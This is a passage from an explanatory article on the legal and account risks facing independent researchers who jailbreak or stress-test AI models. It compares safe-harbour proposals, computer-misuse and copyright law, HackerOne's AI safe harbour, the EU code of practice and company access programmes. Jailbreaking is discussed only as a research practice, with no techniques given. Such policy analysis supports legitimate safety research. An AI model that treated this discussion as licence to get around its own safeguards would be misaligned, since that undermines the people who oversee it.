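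OpenAI went further in 2024. After seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' safe-harbour proposal, it extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers considered the scope ambiguous, and the word "academic" might exclude people such as Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended. The AI company Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" but made no explicit legal promise, according to a post by some of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Google and Meta protected only traditional security research at the time.

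### Legal risk after a ban

A company that wanted to sue a researcher in the United States could try two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues note that applying the CFAA to attacks on AI models is legally complicated, so a researcher can't be sure whether a jailbreak violates it.

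A ban probably makes her legal position worse. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the computer-misuse law. But it found that Power Ventures violated the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook expressly withdrew permission. By that reasoning, a researcher who opens a second account after a ban takes a greater legal risk than she did with the original jailbreak.

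The risk of prosecution is lower, because the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. However, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2024, OpenAI accused an outsider who had tested its model of hacking, as part of its attempt to get a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times dismissed.

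Contracts can also make users liable for a company's losses. Anthropic requires consumers who breach its terms to cover its resulting losses, including reasonable legal fees. Midjourney warned users in its 2023 terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this warning as a way to discourage research into whether the image generator copies artists' work.

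Researchers tried to remove one of these risks by asking the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201. Boucher supported the request with his account of losing access to an image generator. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on the office's advice. The office reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came largely from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The refusal did not make jailbreaking illegal, but it left researchers unsure whether section 1201 prohibits it. The office was probably right that an exemption wouldn't have protected accounts, since a company can ban someone who has broken no law. The government reconsiders exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

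The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear whether the rules covered AI models. In August, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which resolves some of that doubt for ChatGPT. But the right to request data does not include permission to jailbreak the model, so a researcher could receive data from OpenAI and still lose her account for running her own tests.

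### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for studying anything a model does wrong, including giving answers that the usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, bring no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. Anthropic is now the sole judge of good faith, which the safe harbour would not allow.

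Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would not restrict research merely because the findings might hurt its interests. Researchers could appeal a suspension through a transparent process, and the company would reinstate those it had wrongly penalised.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to them and promptly report any flaws. They would keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they found other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

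Longpre and colleagues proposed that a university, government body or nonprofit could vouch for researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys, so that companies wouldn't decide alone who counts as a researcher. The company could trace requests to that institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already worked with the University of Michigan in a similar way to give researchers access to its social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the partners of a US government programme that shares AI resources with researchers, along with international academic institutions.

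Longpre and colleagues warn that, under this arrangement, a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics. A university that is responsible for every misuse also has a reason to turn down the riskiest projects, which may be the most important ones. If someone stole the university's key, the company might have to cut off every researcher who depended on it.

### Abusers who claim to be researchers

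The main objection to a safe harbour is that abusers will claim to be researchers. A fraudster could describe his scam emails as a test of ChatGPT's safeguards, and a company that had promised not to ban researchers might delay banning him long enough for him to send them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses it, and the company can examine their conduct afterwards. They therefore argue that abusers would be no better off with the safe harbour than without it.

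That argument is convincing for lawsuits, because a company can find out what happened before deciding whether to sue, but less so for suspending accounts, because an abuser can do harm while the company waits. The disclosure rules help only a little, since an attacker could report one minor flaw to look honest and keep a more useful one secret.

Longpre and colleagues partly accept this. They say it is a challenge to distinguish researchers from abusers without notable costs to developers, and that exemptions may need to be reviewed in advance, or at least after a suspension that seems unfair. If the company suspends first and reviews quickly, an abuser gains little, but an honest researcher still loses some time. If an institution vets people beforehand, researchers can work without interruption, but those without an institution behind them may be left out. Boucher and Southen both found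 flaws without a university's backing, so vetting in advance could exclude the people whose reports companies had failed to anticipate.

Even a perfect safe harbour from a company would leave some research illegal. The company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't permit someone to generate child sexual abuse images or stop the state from prosecuting a person who does. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours for testing whether a model will produce illegal content.

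### Who has adopted it

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that, a year after the proposal, none of the major AI developers offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. The main developments since then have come from HackerOne and the European Union.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to exempt it from some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the protection covers attempts to bypass safety measures and produce unintended answers. A company can't decide alone that someone acted in bad faith, or withdraw the protection later because of a disagreement.

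Anthropic's disclosure policy differs on both main points, since it doesn't cover model testing and makes the company the only judge of good faith. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own security research programmes. Neither company responded to its request for comment.

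Uptake of HackerOne's older safe harbour suggests that companies could be slow to adopt the AI version. HackerOne introduced the older one in 2022 for traditional security research and switches it on by default for new programmes, but pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an unofficial count from May 2026, found it in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. Companies have to switch on the AI version themselves, so fewer may have adopted it.

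A safe harbour also protects researchers only from action by the company that adopts it. Suppose a bank adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbour for a customer-service chatbot that runs on Claude. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot would have the bank's permission but not Anthropic's. The test could put the bank's access to Claude at risk.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to protecting accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For their most capable models, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators have to meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy. Banning an evaluator over her findings would presumably count as technical retaliation. But the code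 is voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators from those who apply, so it would do little for someone who tests a model from an ordinary account.

### Programmes for verified users

Trusted-access programmes serve people whose legitimate work triggers a model's safeguards. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, each with its own eligibility rules. Members get adjusted safeguards, so a security analyst might receive help with malicious code that Claude would refuse to discuss with the public. OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It relies partly on identity checks.

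These programmes could have helped people such as @log4j, who was taking his television apart, or Hugging Face's investigators, because they wanted to use the model as a tool. They are much less useful to someone who wants to study the model itself. Anthropic doesn't say in its policy that members may jailbreak Claude. A verified virologist can ask Claude about viruses, but a researcher who wants to test whether Claude will give an unverified user the same answers would still need separate authorisation.

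Membership of an access programme doesn't guarantee that an account will stay open. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company suspend or end a customer's access to a programme, or close the whole programme, "with notice, if any", as the programme's own terms specify. A member may still be less likely to lose her account by mistake, because the company already knows who she is and what she does.

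For research on the models themselves, OpenAI selects a network of outside red-teamers through applications, then commissions the work and decides who does it. According to CyberScoop, some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough time to try out a new model but not to track a flaw for months. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme that focuses on subjects such as safety and misuse.

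In 2024, two of the three largest providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had researcher-access programmes, but Google did not. Getting into a programme may depend on whom a researcher knows. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that year that knowing OpenAI employees helped. Companies often didn't tell applicants that they had been rejected, and some applicants never heard back, possibly because too few staff were handling a backlog. These accounts can't show how often companies reject applicants or how long applicants typically wait. Companies could answer both questions by publishing the number of applications, the share they accept and the median time to a decision.

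### How the routes compare

The table compares a company's own programmes with ordinary accounts and with the proposal that universities vouch for researchers.

| Route | Who selects the researcher | What she can study | Company's influence over the work | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nobody | Anything, but testing safeguards usually breaks the rules | It can ban her | Highest, because anyone can sign up |
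| Trusted-access programme | The company | Mostly her own field, with the model as a tool | It can end her membership | Lower, but a dishonest member gets more help than the public |
| Company's red-team network | The company | What the company commissions | It chooses the subject and the people | Low |
| University-backed access (proposed) | The university | Any flaw in the model | Limited, once it has accepted the university | Depends on how well the university vets people |

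Ordinary accounts allow the widest range of studies because nobody has to approve the research question. Midjourney, for example, would have had little reason to commission Southen's study of whether it copied artists' work. Independent researchers can also test a model in languages and situations that the company's own staff don't know well. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders have found this way, including weaker safeguards in less widely spoken languages.

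Company programmes can allow deeper research because they can offer non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable assessments need this kind of access. But companies usually grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Researchers who hope to be invited back may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. The paper recommends safe harbours, which would give some protection to researchers and auditors who follow established best practices.

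The risk of misuse depends on the test as well as the person. Research showing that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English is of almost no use to a fraudster or terrorist, so the chatbot's provider could safely promise not to ban anyone for that kind of work. A test that might produce working instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous even if the researcher is honest, because someone could steal the results. It makes sense to require vetting in advance for the second test but not for the first. Anthropic's ban on unauthorised jailbreaking does not distinguish between low-risk and high-risk tests.
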